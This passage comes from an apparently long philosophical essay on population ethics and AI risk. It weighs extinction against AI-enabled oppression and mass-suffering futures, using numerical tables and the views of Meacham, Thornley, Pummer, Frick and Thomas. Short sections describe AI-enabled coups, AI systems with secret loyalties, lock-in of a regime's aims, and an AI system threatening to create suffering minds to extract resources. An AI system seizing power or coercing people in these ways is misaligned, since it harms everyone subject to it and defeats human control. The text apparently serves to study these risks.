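In the illustration, the loss from extinction is still only the 0.32 trillion years of good life that people alive today lose, since no later people exist to fare badly. Oppression adds a loss of 45 trillion years to the 0.16 trillion that people alive today lose, because each of a trillion later people has a life worth 45 fewer years of good life than their counterpart's in the good future. In the suffering future, the gap is 100 years for each later person.

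| View | Extinction | Oppression | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 50.32 | 45.16 | 100 |
| Only people alive today | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Wide view | 0.32 | 45.16 | 100 |

On the wide view, oppression is about 140 times as bad as extinction, so a funder should work on extinction only if the same money would reduce its probability over 140 times as much as it would reduce the probability of oppression. Adding people has no value in itself on this view, but the number of later people still affects how much is lost under oppression, because a regime that rules more people makes more lives go worse.

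These figures compare each catastrophe with the good future, so they do not imply that humanity should prefer extinction to oppression. If those were the only two options, living people could have at most 20 years each, and extinction would do 0.16 trillion units of harm on Meacham's theory. Oppression would do none, since later people would have lives worth living and no better alternative, so the theory would require us to choose it. The wide view's row is a guide to which catastrophe to prevent while a good future is still possible.

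A further problem with Meacham's version is that it can make extinction the right choice even when the alternative is a mostly good future. Suppose that 1 per cent of later lives in an otherwise good future would be as bad as those in the suffering future. These ten billion lives at −50 amount to 0.5 trillion units of harm, which the happiness of the other 99 per cent does not offset. Extinction does less harm, at 0.32 trillion units.

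Meacham replies that deciding not to have children could do as much harm, through its side effects, as deciding to have them. That is plausible for one couple but not for extinction, which leaves nobody to suffer side effects. Meacham also suggests a better reply, which is to measure harm by each person's expected wellbeing. Someone with a 99 per cent chance of a life with wellbeing of 50 and a 1 per cent chance of one at −50 has an expected wellbeing of 49, so creating them does no expected harm.

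The problem can arise without any misery. Suppose three later people could either have lives worth 1, 2 and 3 or all have lives worth 2. Each future does one unit of harm compared with the other, while extinction does none to later people. It is hard to believe that having two good futures to choose from could be a reason to have neither. A wide theorist would do better to drop this part of Meacham's theory and keep the comparison between oppressed and free lives, which is enough for the row in the table.

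### How long the regime would have to last

In the illustration, the regime lasts ten thousand years, with about 100 million births a year. The loss would be smaller if the regime fell sooner and everyone born afterwards had a life as good as in the good future.

| Length of the regime | Later people born under it | Loss, in trillions | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 4 billion | 0.34 | about as bad |
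| 100 years | 10 billion | 0.61 | twice as bad |
| 1,000 years | 100 billion | 4.66 | 15 times as bad |
| 10,000 years | 1 trillion | 45.16 | 141 times as bad |

The regime becomes worse than extinction if it lasts more than about four decades. The Soviet Union lasted nearly seventy years without AI, although it never ruled the whole world. For the regime to be worse by a large margin, however, it would have to last far longer than any in history. If people alive today could otherwise expect to live 1,400 years each, it would have to last well over a thousand years just to be as bad as extinction.

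### How AI could make oppression last

Past rulers needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check. A head of government could replace officers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

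People could also lose control without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to take part. A state funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work and companies pay the taxes, that reason weakens. A firm or country that kept people in charge at a higher cost would lose ground to competitors that did not, so the change could continue even if almost everyone disliked it.

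Once in place, such an order could be very hard to remove. Rulers die and their successors have other ideas, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could preserve an institution's aims for millions of years or longer. The institution could store those aims in many digital copies and correct any errors by comparing them. AI systems could enforce the aims without ageing, tiring or changing sides, and the institution could check any system whose aims began to drift against an earlier version.

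A regime might not last this long, for several reasons. A dictator who relies on AI for enforcement needs it to stay loyal, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. If the AI turned on the dictator, the plan to preserve one person's aims would have failed, though people might still have no control over their future. Rival powers with advanced AI could resist or undermine the regime. Its leaders might also disagree among themselves, or choose to give up some control even if they were able to fix their values forever. A lasting regime would not have to be cruel, either. But even if life under it were worth 30 instead of 5, oppression would be 63 times as bad as extinction on the wide view.

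No state has kept the same aims for ten thousand years, but every past state depended on human enforcers, so the record is weak evidence about one that does not. Even a sceptic can still accept the reversed order. If an AI-enabled regime had only a 1 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years and would otherwise fall after forty, the expected loss would be about 0.79 trillion units, two and a half times the loss from extinction. At those odds, the difference in badness would usually matter less than how much a programme could reduce each risk.

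### Suffering as a reason, happiness as a permission

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, reaches many of the same verdicts without pairing people. Pummer's theory is about which acts are wrong, not which outcomes are better. It distinguishes reasons that can make an act morally required from reasons that can only make it permissible. In this theory, the suffering in a possible life can make it wrong to create that life, while the happiness in it can only help make creating it permissible.

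Creating Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, is permissible if the alternative is to create nobody, because her happiness justifies her suffering. Creating her becomes wrong if we could instead create Bobby, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Amy would have no more happiness than Bobby, so nothing would justify the extra suffering.

Pummer's view has more difficulty with cases in which possible people differ only in how much happiness they would have. If Amy would have 40 years of happiness and Bobby 60, and neither would suffer, Pummer accepts that we may create either. Pummer suspects that people who disagree are not really imagining a life free of even boredom or frustration. If each would also have six months of suffering, Pummer holds that Bobby's additional happiness partly "silences" the reason against creating him. The reason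 against creating Amy is then stronger, so it is wrong to create her instead of Bobby.

For this reason, Pummer's theory treats different kinds of oppression differently. A life under a regime might be worth 5 because it contains 50 units of happiness and 45 of suffering, or because it contains little of either. The theory gives a strong reason to prevent the first kind of regime and a weaker one to prevent the second. A regime in which AI kept people comfortable but powerless might be of the second kind, but that would depend partly on whether they wanted the control they lacked, because Pummer uses "suffering" for anything that makes a life go badly, including frustrated desires.

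Pummer accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction but denies that any of it comes from the happiness of possible people. Pummer also denies that there is pressure to settle space if the only result would be more total happiness. Future happiness can still justify a choice. Pummer finds it plausible that we may perform an act that would very probably lead to 10^20 happy people, even if that means failing to save 100 existing people, but leaves open whether a one-in-a-billion chance of the same result would be enough. A donor moved by the thought of a long and happy future might therefore be permitted to fund work to prevent extinction, but would have no duty to do so for that reason.

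Pummer also leaves open how to weigh helping existing people against the suffering of future ones. The theory supports the general direction of the wide view, but it cannot give a figure like 140.

### Two levers

Thornley's argument against the wide view starts from the same example of Amy, who would have a welfare of 1, and Bobby, who would have a welfare of 100. On the wide view, if we must create exactly one of them, we must create Bobby. The view also permits creating Amy when the only alternative is to create nobody, and permits not creating Bobby when he is the only person we could create.

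Now suppose that pulling the left of two levers creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from existing. If we decide about the levers one after the other, each pull seems permissible. But if someone ties them together, so that we must pull both or neither, pulling both is wrong on the wide view, even though the result is the same. It is hard to see why tying the levers together should make a moral difference.

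A wide theorist could say that pulling both levers is wrong even when they are separate, but then what we may do today depends on what we did long ago. If a friend asked us whether to have a child, we would need to know about the friend's past decisions as well as the child's prospects. Having the child would be a duty if the friend already had a child whose life was worse than this one's would be, and wrong if the friend had once declined to have a child who would have been happier.

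One reply is to judge the whole plan in advance. Before pulling either lever, we know that we could create Bobby alone, so we should not plan to create Amy alone. Once Amy exists, creating Bobby alone is no longer possible, and declining to create him is permissible. This handles the friend's case better, but someone who pulls the first lever without a plan can still take two permissible steps to a result that would have been wrong to choose in a single step.

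If the arguments against both narrow and wide views succeed, the happiness of people who might never exist gives us a reason to create them, and extinction again destroys something of enormous value. That is not enough by itself to make extinction the worst risk. It is worse than oppression on the total view, but only by 50.32 to 45.16, and oppression is still worse on a critical-level view with the level set at 10.

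A second argument by Francis attacks neutrality directly. A hundred people exist, and ten billion others might.

| Outcome | The hundred existing people | The ten billion others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | not created |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, because the existing people gain and the extra people have good lives. C seems better than B, because a tiny loss to a hundred people brings a huge gain to ten billion. So C is better than A, and the only difference between them is ten billion extra happy people.

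Meacham's theory blocks the last step. When all three outcomes are available, A and C each involve 100 units of harm, so both are permissible. B involves 590 billion units, because the ten billion people could have had a welfare level of 100. Thornley objects that this is harm only in a technical sense. In that sense, I would harm a stranger by giving them £10 when I could have given £11. The objection is serious, but anyone who already thinks an option's permissibility depends on the alternatives can accept the result.

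### Splitting Anna

In Thornley's fission paper, surgeons can divide Anna's brain and place each half in a copy of her body. Without the operation, her life would have a wellbeing of 80. With it, her life up to the operation would have a wellbeing of 70, and her two successors, Lefty and Righty, would each have a wellbeing of 100 afterwards. Each successor would be connected to Anna in every way that plausibly matters for survival.

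A person-affecting theorist has to decide whether Anna's successors, Lefty and Righty, are extra people. If they are, their happiness gives no reason to operate, although the operation seems wonderful for Anna. Counting each successor's wellbeing at half weight fails in a variant where Anna has 10 before the operation and each successor has 60. The half-weighted total is 70, less than the 80 she would have without the operation, yet Thornley argues that the operation would make her better off. If the successors' wellbeing counts in full, the number of successors matters again. Enough successors with lives barely worth living would then outweigh one wonderful life, which is a form of the repugnant conclusion.

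Thornley extends the case to extinction by imagining that humans reproduce by splitting, so that everyone in the far future is a continuation of somebody alive now. If survival would lead to 10^17 wonderful stretches of life, a person-affecting theory that counts successors in full and maximises the expected sum would require the present generation to give up nearly everything good in its lives for an eight-in-ten-million increase in the chance of survival. Total utilitarianism implies the same for ordinary descendants, and avoiding that implication was supposed to be an advantage of person-affecting views.

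One can reply that a sacrifice for one's own continuation is easier to justify than a sacrifice for strangers who might never exist. Thornley thinks this reply helps little, since the sacrifice is just as large and the chance of success just as small. Even if Thornley is right, the fission argument only removes one reason for preferring a person-affecting view. It does not show that ordinary future people count as the total view says, so ranking extinction first again would require other arguments. But fission may become possible. If living people could one day run as software and copy themselves, extinction would deprive them of those copies' lives, and even a narrow view might have to count that loss.

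### Must there be one right answer?

Some defenders of person-affecting views reject the demand, behind most of these objections, for a single account of what is best for everyone who might exist. We can ask what the members of a fixed population want and need, but when our choice determines who will exist, it also determines which interests will exist. There may then be no fact about how to weigh the interests of the people we could create against those of people who already exist.

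On this approach, people can reasonably devote most of their effort to those who exist or certainly will, and owe possible people only minimal consideration. Creating Amy with welfare 1 when it would have been just as easy to create Bobby with welfare 100 fails to give them that consideration. Someone who thinks no life is worth starting would create neither, and someone who values every good life would create both, but nobody who had considered Amy's and Bobby's interests would create only Amy. Creating only Amy is easier to excuse if creating Bobby would have required great sacrifice.

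This explains why a person-affecting theory might give incomplete answers about levers and past births and still have value. It also weakens the wide view's case against oppression. Anyone who casually consigned a trillion people to life under a dictatorship would still violate a minimum duty of care, but that duty gives no reason to count each of their losses equally with a loss to someone alive now. If the living come first, extinction again ranks highest, but with the small stakes it has on the narrow view.

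## The Asymmetry and suffering-focused views: why suffering risks come first

Minimal consideration for possible people seems far too little when their lives would be miserable. Someone can think there is no duty to create Bobby, whose life would go very well, and still think it seriously wrong to create a person who would live in constant agony. The Asymmetry combines these two judgements. It ranks suffering risk well above extinction risk, and on some versions preventing extinction does more harm than good.

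### Why misery and happiness might count differently

A defender of the Asymmetry has to answer McMahan's challenge that if coming into existence can't benefit a happy child, it can't harm a miserable one either. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, answers by comparing procreation with promising. We have a reason not to make a promise we won't be able to keep, but no reason to make one just because we could keep it. The reason has the form "if you make a promise, keep it", and people who never promise anything comply with it. Frick thinks our reason to give people good lives has the same form: if we create someone, that person's life should be worth living. People comply by having a happy child or no child and violate it only by having a miserable one, so the argument doesn't need to compare a life with non-existence.

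The analogy rests on the claim that happiness matters because people matter, whereas the total view values people for the happiness they contain. On this account, if a happy person never exists, there is nobody whose missing happiness could be a concern. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise the account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but consider it more plausible than earlier ones. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Frick conflates two distinctions when criticising the total view.

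The analogy also has a weak point, because keeping a promise mostly spares somebody a wrong, while a good life contains friendships and pleasures that the person is glad to have. Frick accepts that creating someone with a good life benefits that person, and denies only that this benefit is a reason to create them. Anyone who thinks benefits always count in favour of an act will not find the comparison convincing.

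### Views that put suffering first

Suffering-focused views start from how much suffering matters, not from whether coming into existence can be a benefit or a harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses the term for any view that gives primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, and notes that most such views value other things too. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks readers to imagine walking past a house where somebody is in torment. If we could end it at no risk to ourselves, hardly anything else would seem as important. Vinding then asks why it should matter who the victim is, or how far away they are.

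Almost everyone would agree about the house, including total utilitarians who would accept some agony in a future with enough joy. They can agree because the example compares torment with a passer-by's other plans, not with great happiness for other people. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, answers them by denying that positive wellbeing exists. Knutsson reports never having noticed an experience that deserved to be called better than neutral, and says that even major accomplishments brought mainly relief. If that is true of everyone, there is no happiness to weigh against suffering. Many people describe their own lives differently, however, and Knutsson concedes that this may be a basic disagreement about how to classify experiences.

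For AI risk, it matters which of three positions somebody holds:

- On the strict form of the Asymmetry, good lives never make up for bad ones. Any misery in a future counts against creating it, however happy everyone else would be.
- On the soft form, good lives can make up for bad ones, so creating a mostly happy population is permissible. But good lives never give us a reason to create anyone. Pummer holds a view of this kind.
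- On a weighted view, happy lives do give us a reason to create people, but suffering counts for more than happiness.

### The strict form in numbers

The table adds the strict form to the illustration. Losses are in trillions of years of good life.

| View | Extinction | Oppression | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 50.32 | 45.16 | 100 |
| Wide view | 0.32 | 45.16 | 100 |
| Strict Asymmetry | 0.32 | 0.16 | 50 |

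Extinction again counts as a loss only for people alive today. Under oppression they lose half as much, and the regime harms nobody born later as long as their lives are worth living. The loss from the suffering future is 50 trillion instead of 100 trillion, because the misery counts but the missing happiness doesn't.

A suffering catastrophe is therefore about 156 times as bad as extinction. Oppression ranks last, but that ranking could easily change. If a crueller regime lowered each later life from 5 to −5, the loss from oppression would be 5.16 trillion, and oppression would rank above extinction. Someone who combined the Asymmetry with the wide view would also keep the figure of 45.16 for oppression.

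Preventing extinction also makes the suffering future possible. Suppose that humanity's survival leads to either the good future or the suffering future. Preventing extinction then saves 0.32 trillion years for people alive today, but adds an expected loss of 50 trillion multiplied by the chance of the suffering future. The two amounts are equal when that chance is 0.64 per cent. If the chance is higher, preventing extinction is harmful overall on the strict form.

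As on Meacham's theory, a small miserable minority can make a future no better than extinction, even if everyone else flourishes. The threshold is reached if 0.64 per cent of later people are certain to have lives at −50. It rises if living people have more to lose. If each could otherwise expect 1,400 good years, they would lose 11.2 trillion good years in total through extinction, and the threshold would be about 22 per cent.

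A weighted view can set an equally low threshold for a different reason. If misery counts *w* times as much as happiness, preventing extinction is harmful when the chance of the suffering future exceeds 50.32/(50 + 50*w*).

| Weight on misery | Chance of the suffering future above which preventing extinction is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 (the total view) | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

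Someone who thinks a happy future would be very good, but who gives misery a hundred times the weight of happiness, reaches nearly the same conclusion about extinction as someone who holds the strict form of the view.

### Why minimising expected harm forbids almost every birth

The threshold of 0.64 per cent assumes that we should minimise expected harm, measured as Meacham measures it but without pairing different people. Thomas (2019) argues in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* that nobody should accept this rule.

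In Thomas's counterexample, someone must choose whether to create Eve, whose welfare depends on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads or tails, she will have a wonderful life, with welfare of 100. If it lands on its edge, she will have a slightly bad life, with welfare of −1. The rule forbids creating Eve because doing so involves a tiny amount of expected harm, while creating nobody involves none. Since every real child has some chance of a bad life, the rule forbids almost every birth, however good the child's prospects.

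Meacham's own suggestion was to measure harm by each person's expected wellbeing, which gives the right answer about Eve. But it has trouble with people who might not exist. If non-existence counts as zero, then failing to create someone who would have a life at 10 deprives that person of 10 expected units, and we have a duty to create happy people after all. We could make an exception for people who are certain never to exist. Thomas then compares two options:

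- Adam and Eve both exist for certain, each at 10.
- Adam has 15, and Eve exists only if the coin lands on its edge, in which case she also has 15.

The exception does not apply to the second option, because Eve has a tiny chance of existing. Her expected wellbeing there is close to zero, so the theory counts a loss to her of almost 10 and forbids the option. Yet it would have permitted an option in which she had no chance of existing. It is hard to see why adding a tiny chance of a very good life should make an option impermissible.

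Thomas proposes a different principle, the Expectational Asymmetry. If the extra people would all have bad lives in expectation, we ought not to create them. If they would all have good lives in expectation, we may create them but don't have to. Under this principle, creating Eve is clearly permissible.

### What good prospects for some people can justify

Thomas extends the principle from risks to a single person to groups, using a case in which we could create Eve and Cain with welfare 10 each and Abel with welfare −1. Under a rule that minimises harm, we should create none of them, because Abel would be harmed.

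Suppose instead that chance will decide which of three people gets the bad life. Each of the three has good prospects, so the Expectational Asymmetry permits creating them. But we know in advance that the result will be two good lives and one slightly bad one, as with Eve, Cain and Abel. Thomas argues that the two choices should be judged the same way. Creating a group is then permissible if its members would have good lives on average, which is the soft form of the Asymmetry.

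The illustration needs this step because the trillion victims in the suffering future are not the people who would have flourished in the good future, and none of them could have had a good life. Frick discusses the same problem in ordinary procreation. Some genetic conditions make life miserable, and a person who has one could not have existed without it. Parents can't tell a child with such a condition that it had a good chance of a happy life, only that they would probably have had a different, happy child.

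Frick discounts each possible victim's complaint by how unlikely it was to arise, then compares it with the burden that a ban on having children would place on would-be parents. This works better for a tiny risk than for a large one. Thomas instead relies on the general principle that two choices deserve the same treatment if, however events turn out, the same numbers of people face the same possible levels of wellbeing in both, whoever those people are. We may therefore reason as if the same trillion people faced both the good future and the suffering future. Someone who thinks the risk must be justified separately to each person who could only have been miserable can reject this principle, and would then have a reason to stay closer to the strict form.

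### From 0.64 to 50 per cent

If the chance of the suffering future is *q*, the expected wellbeing of a later person is

50(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 50 − 100*q*,

which is positive until *q* reaches 50 per cent. Including the small benefit to people alive today, preventing extinction becomes wrong only when the chance of the suffering future exceeds 50.32 per cent. This is where the total view also turns against survival. The two rules agree about the facts and about the Asymmetry, but one sets a threshold almost eighty times as high as the other. The treatment of uncertainty therefore matters as much as the Asymmetry itself.

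Below that threshold, a further choice determines whether preventing extinction is a duty. Happy lives might make up only for miserable lives, or also for losses to people who exist in any case. Thomas writes down a formula for each version. Applied to the illustration, they give these verdicts on preventing extinction:

| Chance of the suffering future | Minimise expected harm | Happy lives offset only miserable lives | Happy lives also offset losses to the living |
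|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.64% | required | required | required |
| 0.64% to about 50% | wrong | required | optional |
| Above about 50% | wrong | wrong | wrong |

At a chance of 10 per cent, for example, survival brings later people an expected 5 trillion units of misery and 45 trillion of happiness. If happy lives can offset only miserable ones, the happiness cancels the misery, and the 0.32 trillion at stake for the living makes preventing extinction a duty. In the last column, the 0.32 trillion first offsets part of the misery, which leaves 4.68 trillion against survival. The happiness can cancel this remainder but can't provide a reason for survival, so either choice is permissible. It is odd that the duty to save eight billion people becomes weaker when happy lives can offset more.

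Suffering risk ranks first in every column. Replacing the suffering future with the good one prevents 50 trillion units of misery, with no loss of happiness to weigh against it. Preventing extinction is worth at most 0.32 trillion units. The choice of rule for uncertainty affects whether preventing extinction is good, bad or optional, but it doesn't change which catastrophe is worst.

### Saving the future or improving it

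Thomas ends with a choice between three policies: doing nothing and two alternative projects. If we do nothing, humanity will very probably have a great future of 10^20 good lives. But there is a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a drab future, with the same number of people as the great future but lives that are on average barely worth living. One project would replace the chance of extinction with a chance of the great future, and the other would replace the chance of the drab future in the same way. Both would require the same sacrifice from people alive today. Thomas chooses the numbers so that, on the total view, either project is better than doing nothing and the two are equally good.

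Thomas applies four theories of the Asymmetry. Two treat a future person's identity as important, as narrow views do, while the other two follow the wide view. Within each pair, one theory lets extra happy lives justify costs to the living and the other does not. Comparing options two at a time can lead in a circle on such theories. Suppose that the options are

- Adam alone at 100,
- Adam, Eve and Cain at 105 each, or
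- Adam at 95, with Eve and Cain at 125 each.

The second option seems better than the first, since Adam gains and the others have good lives. The third seems better than the second, since the same people are better off on average. Yet we may choose the first over the third for Adam's sake. Thomas resolves such cycles with a method from voting theory. The method rules out an option if reasons of a certain strength favor moving from it to another option, directly or through a series of steps, and no equally strong reasons favor moving back, directly or in steps.

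All four theories then rule out doing nothing. The two that let happy lives justify burdens on the living permit either project, while the other two permit only improving the drab future. None of the four requires the project that prevents extinction, and Thomas thinks it would be hard to change the example so that any of them did.

The case against doing nothing rests on the assumption that the drab future contains enough miserable lives to outweigh the loss to people alive now. That is quite plausible, because even a tiny share of 10^20 people is far more than eight billion. The case also depends on how happiness offsets misery. On one version that Thomas tentatively rejects, the happy lives in each future offset the miserable ones in the same future, and we would be required to do nothing.

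In Thomas's example, extinction means only that no future people exist, and preventing it makes the living worse off. If AI killed everyone, however, the living would be its main victims on these theories. So preventing extinction can be a duty in the illustration, but it never is in Thomas's example. The duty would still be far weaker than the duty to prevent vast suffering.

### How AI could cause suffering on a vast scale

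*Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts suffering risks by whether the suffering is a side effect of pursuing other goals, is inflicted deliberately, or arises naturally. AI could cause the first two kinds and might either relieve or spread the third.

Digital minds could suffer as a side effect. A company or an AI system might run billions of simulated people or animals for research, or train its software in ways that involve something like pain. If the suffering cost nothing, whoever runs the software would have no financial reason to stop it. Factory farming shows that people can cause suffering on a huge scale without malice. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10 and gave caged hens −8 and −7. We don't know whether software can suffer. If it can't, AI could still help to produce suffering in animals and people.

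Deliberate cruelty is less common than indifference, but AI could remove some of its limits. Past torturers needed accomplices, and their victims eventually died. A sadistic ruler who controlled digital minds could keep victims alive indefinitely and copy them. Technology also doesn't necessarily make cruelty milder. Knutsson cites a historian's finding that late twentieth-century torture methods caused more intense pain than earlier ones.

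Conflict between AI systems could lead to great suffering even if neither side wanted it for its own sake. Suppose one system cares about human wellbeing and a rival does not. The rival could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the first system gave up resources. If the first system refused, the rival might carry out the threat to make its future threats credible.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* lists misuse, conflict, harmful institutions, and the concentration of political or economic power among the dangers. If power became so concentrated that nobody could remove a ruler, that ruler could impose terrible suffering and take away people's control over their future. Work against AI-enabled coups might therefore reduce both suffering risk and oppression risk.

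All of these scenarios are speculative. The evidence for them is mostly analogies with farms, wars and past tyrannies, and how likely they are depends on what a surviving civilisation would be like.

### What to work on if the worst outcomes matter most

Someone who holds one of these views should generally try to prevent the worst futures rather than perfect the good ones. Suppose one person in a hundred would be miserable, at −50, in an otherwise good future. Eliminating all of that misery would prevent 0.5 trillion units of suffering, and lowering the chance of the suffering future by one percentage point would prevent just as much in expectation. Plans to create a very good future also tend to attract more support than plans to avoid a terrible one, so extra money may do more for the latter.

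Technical work on AI alignment, which aims to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, is harder to assess. Knutsson points out that, unlike other causes of extinction, an AI with arbitrary goals might kill everyone and then create many suffering minds in pursuit of those goals. The illustration assumes that extinction leaves no one behind, but if human extinction through AI could also lead to vast suffering, that would be a reason to prevent it. On the strict form, preventing extinction would then be harmful only if survival raised the chance of the suffering future by more than 0.64 percentage points.

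Successful alignment would prevent much of this suffering, because an AI that cared about suffering would not cause it for small gains in efficiency. But a near miss could be worse than complete failure. An AI with arbitrary goals might have little use for conscious minds, whereas one that tried to create as many happy minds as possible, but misunderstood happiness, could fill the universe with miserable ones. Rivals could also threaten the things that an AI with human values cared about.

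These dangers make some kinds of safety work more important than others. If people can still correct a system after launch, they have time to notice a mistake. A system with a limited task is safer than one that tries to implement a complete theory of human values at the first attempt. Research on how AI systems bargain could make threats less likely to succeed, and so less worth making. People who mainly want to prevent extinction have reasons to support most of this work too, but they would put less effort into reducing an already small chance of the very worst failures.

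*The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* applies the same approach to policy. It notes that concerns about national security, cyberattacks, bioweapons and existential risk motivate many current proposals for governing AI, and recommends checking whether those proposals also reduce suffering. For example, rules about the treatment of digital minds could be a high priority for someone worried about suffering but a low one for a government worried about bioweapons.

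A common reply is that we should first make sure humanity survives and leave these problems to wiser descendants, who might decide not to create digital minds, or might settle space only with great care. But waiting for them does little to prevent the greater danger. Descendants who are wise, compassionate and in control are the ones least likely to allow a suffering catastrophe. It is more likely to happen if they never gain control, or if someone makes an irreversible mistake before they do.

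### Do these views welcome extinction?

The most common objection to putting suffering first is that it would justify killing everyone. The objection usually targets negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only duty is to minimise suffering. Killing everyone painlessly would end human suffering, so the theory seems to require it. Knutsson traces the argument to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own theory in 1955, and to R. N. Smart, who published an English version in 1958. In 2013 Toby Ord wrote that a thorough negative utilitarian "would support the destruction of the world (even by violent means)".

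The objection applies less directly to the strict Asymmetry, which, unlike negative utilitarianism, counts even a painless death as a harm to someone who would otherwise have had good years ahead. But above the 0.64 per cent threshold, the harm to the living is too small to change the strict Asymmetry's verdict.

Knutsson replies that other utilitarians have the same problem. On the total view, it would be right to kill everyone painlessly, even in a paradise without suffering, if the killer could replace them with a population whose total wellbeing was slightly greater. Knutsson finds killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to produce more happiness, since most people accept euthanasia for badly injured animals and the use of force against an attacker. This is a fair reply to a total utilitarian who uses the objection, but it doesn't make either theory acceptable to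 someone who thinks both killings would be monstrous.

Other replies are practical. Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who hold different values and want humanity to survive. A movement that threatened everyone else would lose any chance of influencing how society treats animals or digital minds. Uncertainty also weighs heavily against destruction, because a failed attempt could leave survivors in a more violent world. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them, and another intelligent species might eventually evolve and do worse.

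These practical reasons are strong and apply to every real decision, but they do not show that killing everyone would be wrong if it were sure to succeed. Knutsson makes a similar point about the suggestion that a good utilitarian would cultivate a character incapable of mass murder. Even if that is the best character to have, the theory still implies that the killing is right whenever it would minimise suffering.

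Rights give a more direct answer. Knutsson and Vinding describe views that centre on the duty to minimise suffering but include other duties and rights that protect life and autonomy. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises negative utilitarianism so that the need not to have one's autonomy crushed counts alongside the need not to suffer. If meeting some people's needs would frustrate the needs of others, the theory does not automatically settle what to do, and fuller ethical analysis is needed. People can also reject the extreme theory and still give suffering special weight. Knutsson lists the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist among those who have endorsed the world-destruction argument, but both call themselves members of the negative utilitarian family, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*.

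A right to life rules out murder, but it may not settle whether to spend money on preventing extinction, since failing to fund such work is not the same as killing. It also doesn't cover extinction without killing. Frick discusses a thought experiment by Jonathan Glover in which everyone alive could take a drug that made them infertile but blissfully happy. If everyone agreed to take it, nobody's rights would be violated and no living person would lose out. Glover still thinks it would be wrong to let humanity end this way, and many people agree.

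Frick tries to explain that reaction without giving up the Asymmetry. We think a language or a rare species is worth preserving for its own sake, but this doesn't commit us to wanting as many speakers or animals as possible. Frick argues that humanity, with its art, science and capacity for moral thought, deserves to survive for the same kind of reason. The philosopher James Lenman objects that if humanity is valuable in itself, a larger population now should be as desirable as a longer future. Frick replies that cherishing something means wanting it to last rather than wanting more of it.

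This is a plausible reason to regret extinction even if nobody is harmed, though it comes with no figure to compare with 0.32 or 50 trillion. Frick also accepts that this reason would no longer be decisive if conditions became so bleak that future lives were not worth living. Someone who holds the Asymmetry can therefore work to prevent extinction for humanity's sake and still put suffering risk first, because survival in the suffering future would not be worth having on Frick's account either.

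## Acting under uncertainty about which theory is right

Many people accept parts of several of these theories but find something they can't believe in each. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) think this is the right reaction to the impossibility theorems. A funder still has to choose this year's grants. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing under moral uncertainty, and two people with the same degree of belief, or credence, in each theory can put different AI risks first because they follow different rules.

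### Averaging over the theories

The rule with the largest literature is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. For an option *A* and theories *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, the expected choiceworthiness is

EC(*A*) = *P*(*T*₁) × *c*₁(*A*) + *P*(*T*₂) × *c*₂(*A*) + … + *P*(*T*ₙ) × *c*ₙ(*A*),

where *P* is the person's credence in a theory and *c* is the option's choiceworthiness on that theory.

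*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) describes a lottery winner who has 40 per cent credence in an impartial theory and 60 per cent in one that favours close family. A gift to a malaria charity scores 1,000 on the impartial theory and 40 on the family one, while a gift to relatives scores 10 and 60. Weighted by credence, the averages are 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives, so the winner should give to the charity even though the family theory seems to them more likely to be true. People reason the same way when they wear a seat belt on a journey that will almost certainly be safe.

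The illustration applies the rule to AI for a funder with 5 per cent credence in the total view and 95 per cent in the narrow view that only people alive today count. Losses are in trillions of years of good life.

| Future | From the total view (5%) | From the narrow view (95%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2.52 | 0.30 | 2.82 |
| Oppression | 2.26 | 0.15 | 2.41 |
| Suffering | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |

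The total view accounts for 89 per cent of the figure for extinction, 94 per cent of the figure for oppression and all of the figure for suffering. The suffering future therefore ranks first even for someone who is 95 per cent confident in a theory that gives it no weight. It overtakes extinction once credence in the total view exceeds 0.64 per cent.

### Why large populations favour the total view

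Greaves and Ord show that this pattern is general. In one of their cases, an action makes everyone alive slightly better off but adds a small chance of extinction. Let *b* be the total benefit to the living, *p* the added chance of extinction, *N* the number of future people and *w* their average wellbeing. Suppose a person has credence *c* in the total view and 1 − *c* in the narrow view.

1. On the narrow view, taking the risk is better by *b*, however many future people there might be.
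2. On the total view, taking the risk is worse by *pNw* − *b*, which grows with *N*.
3. Weighted by credence, the case against taking the risk is *c*(*pNw* − *b*) − (1 − *c*)*b*, which simplifies to *cpNw* − *b*.
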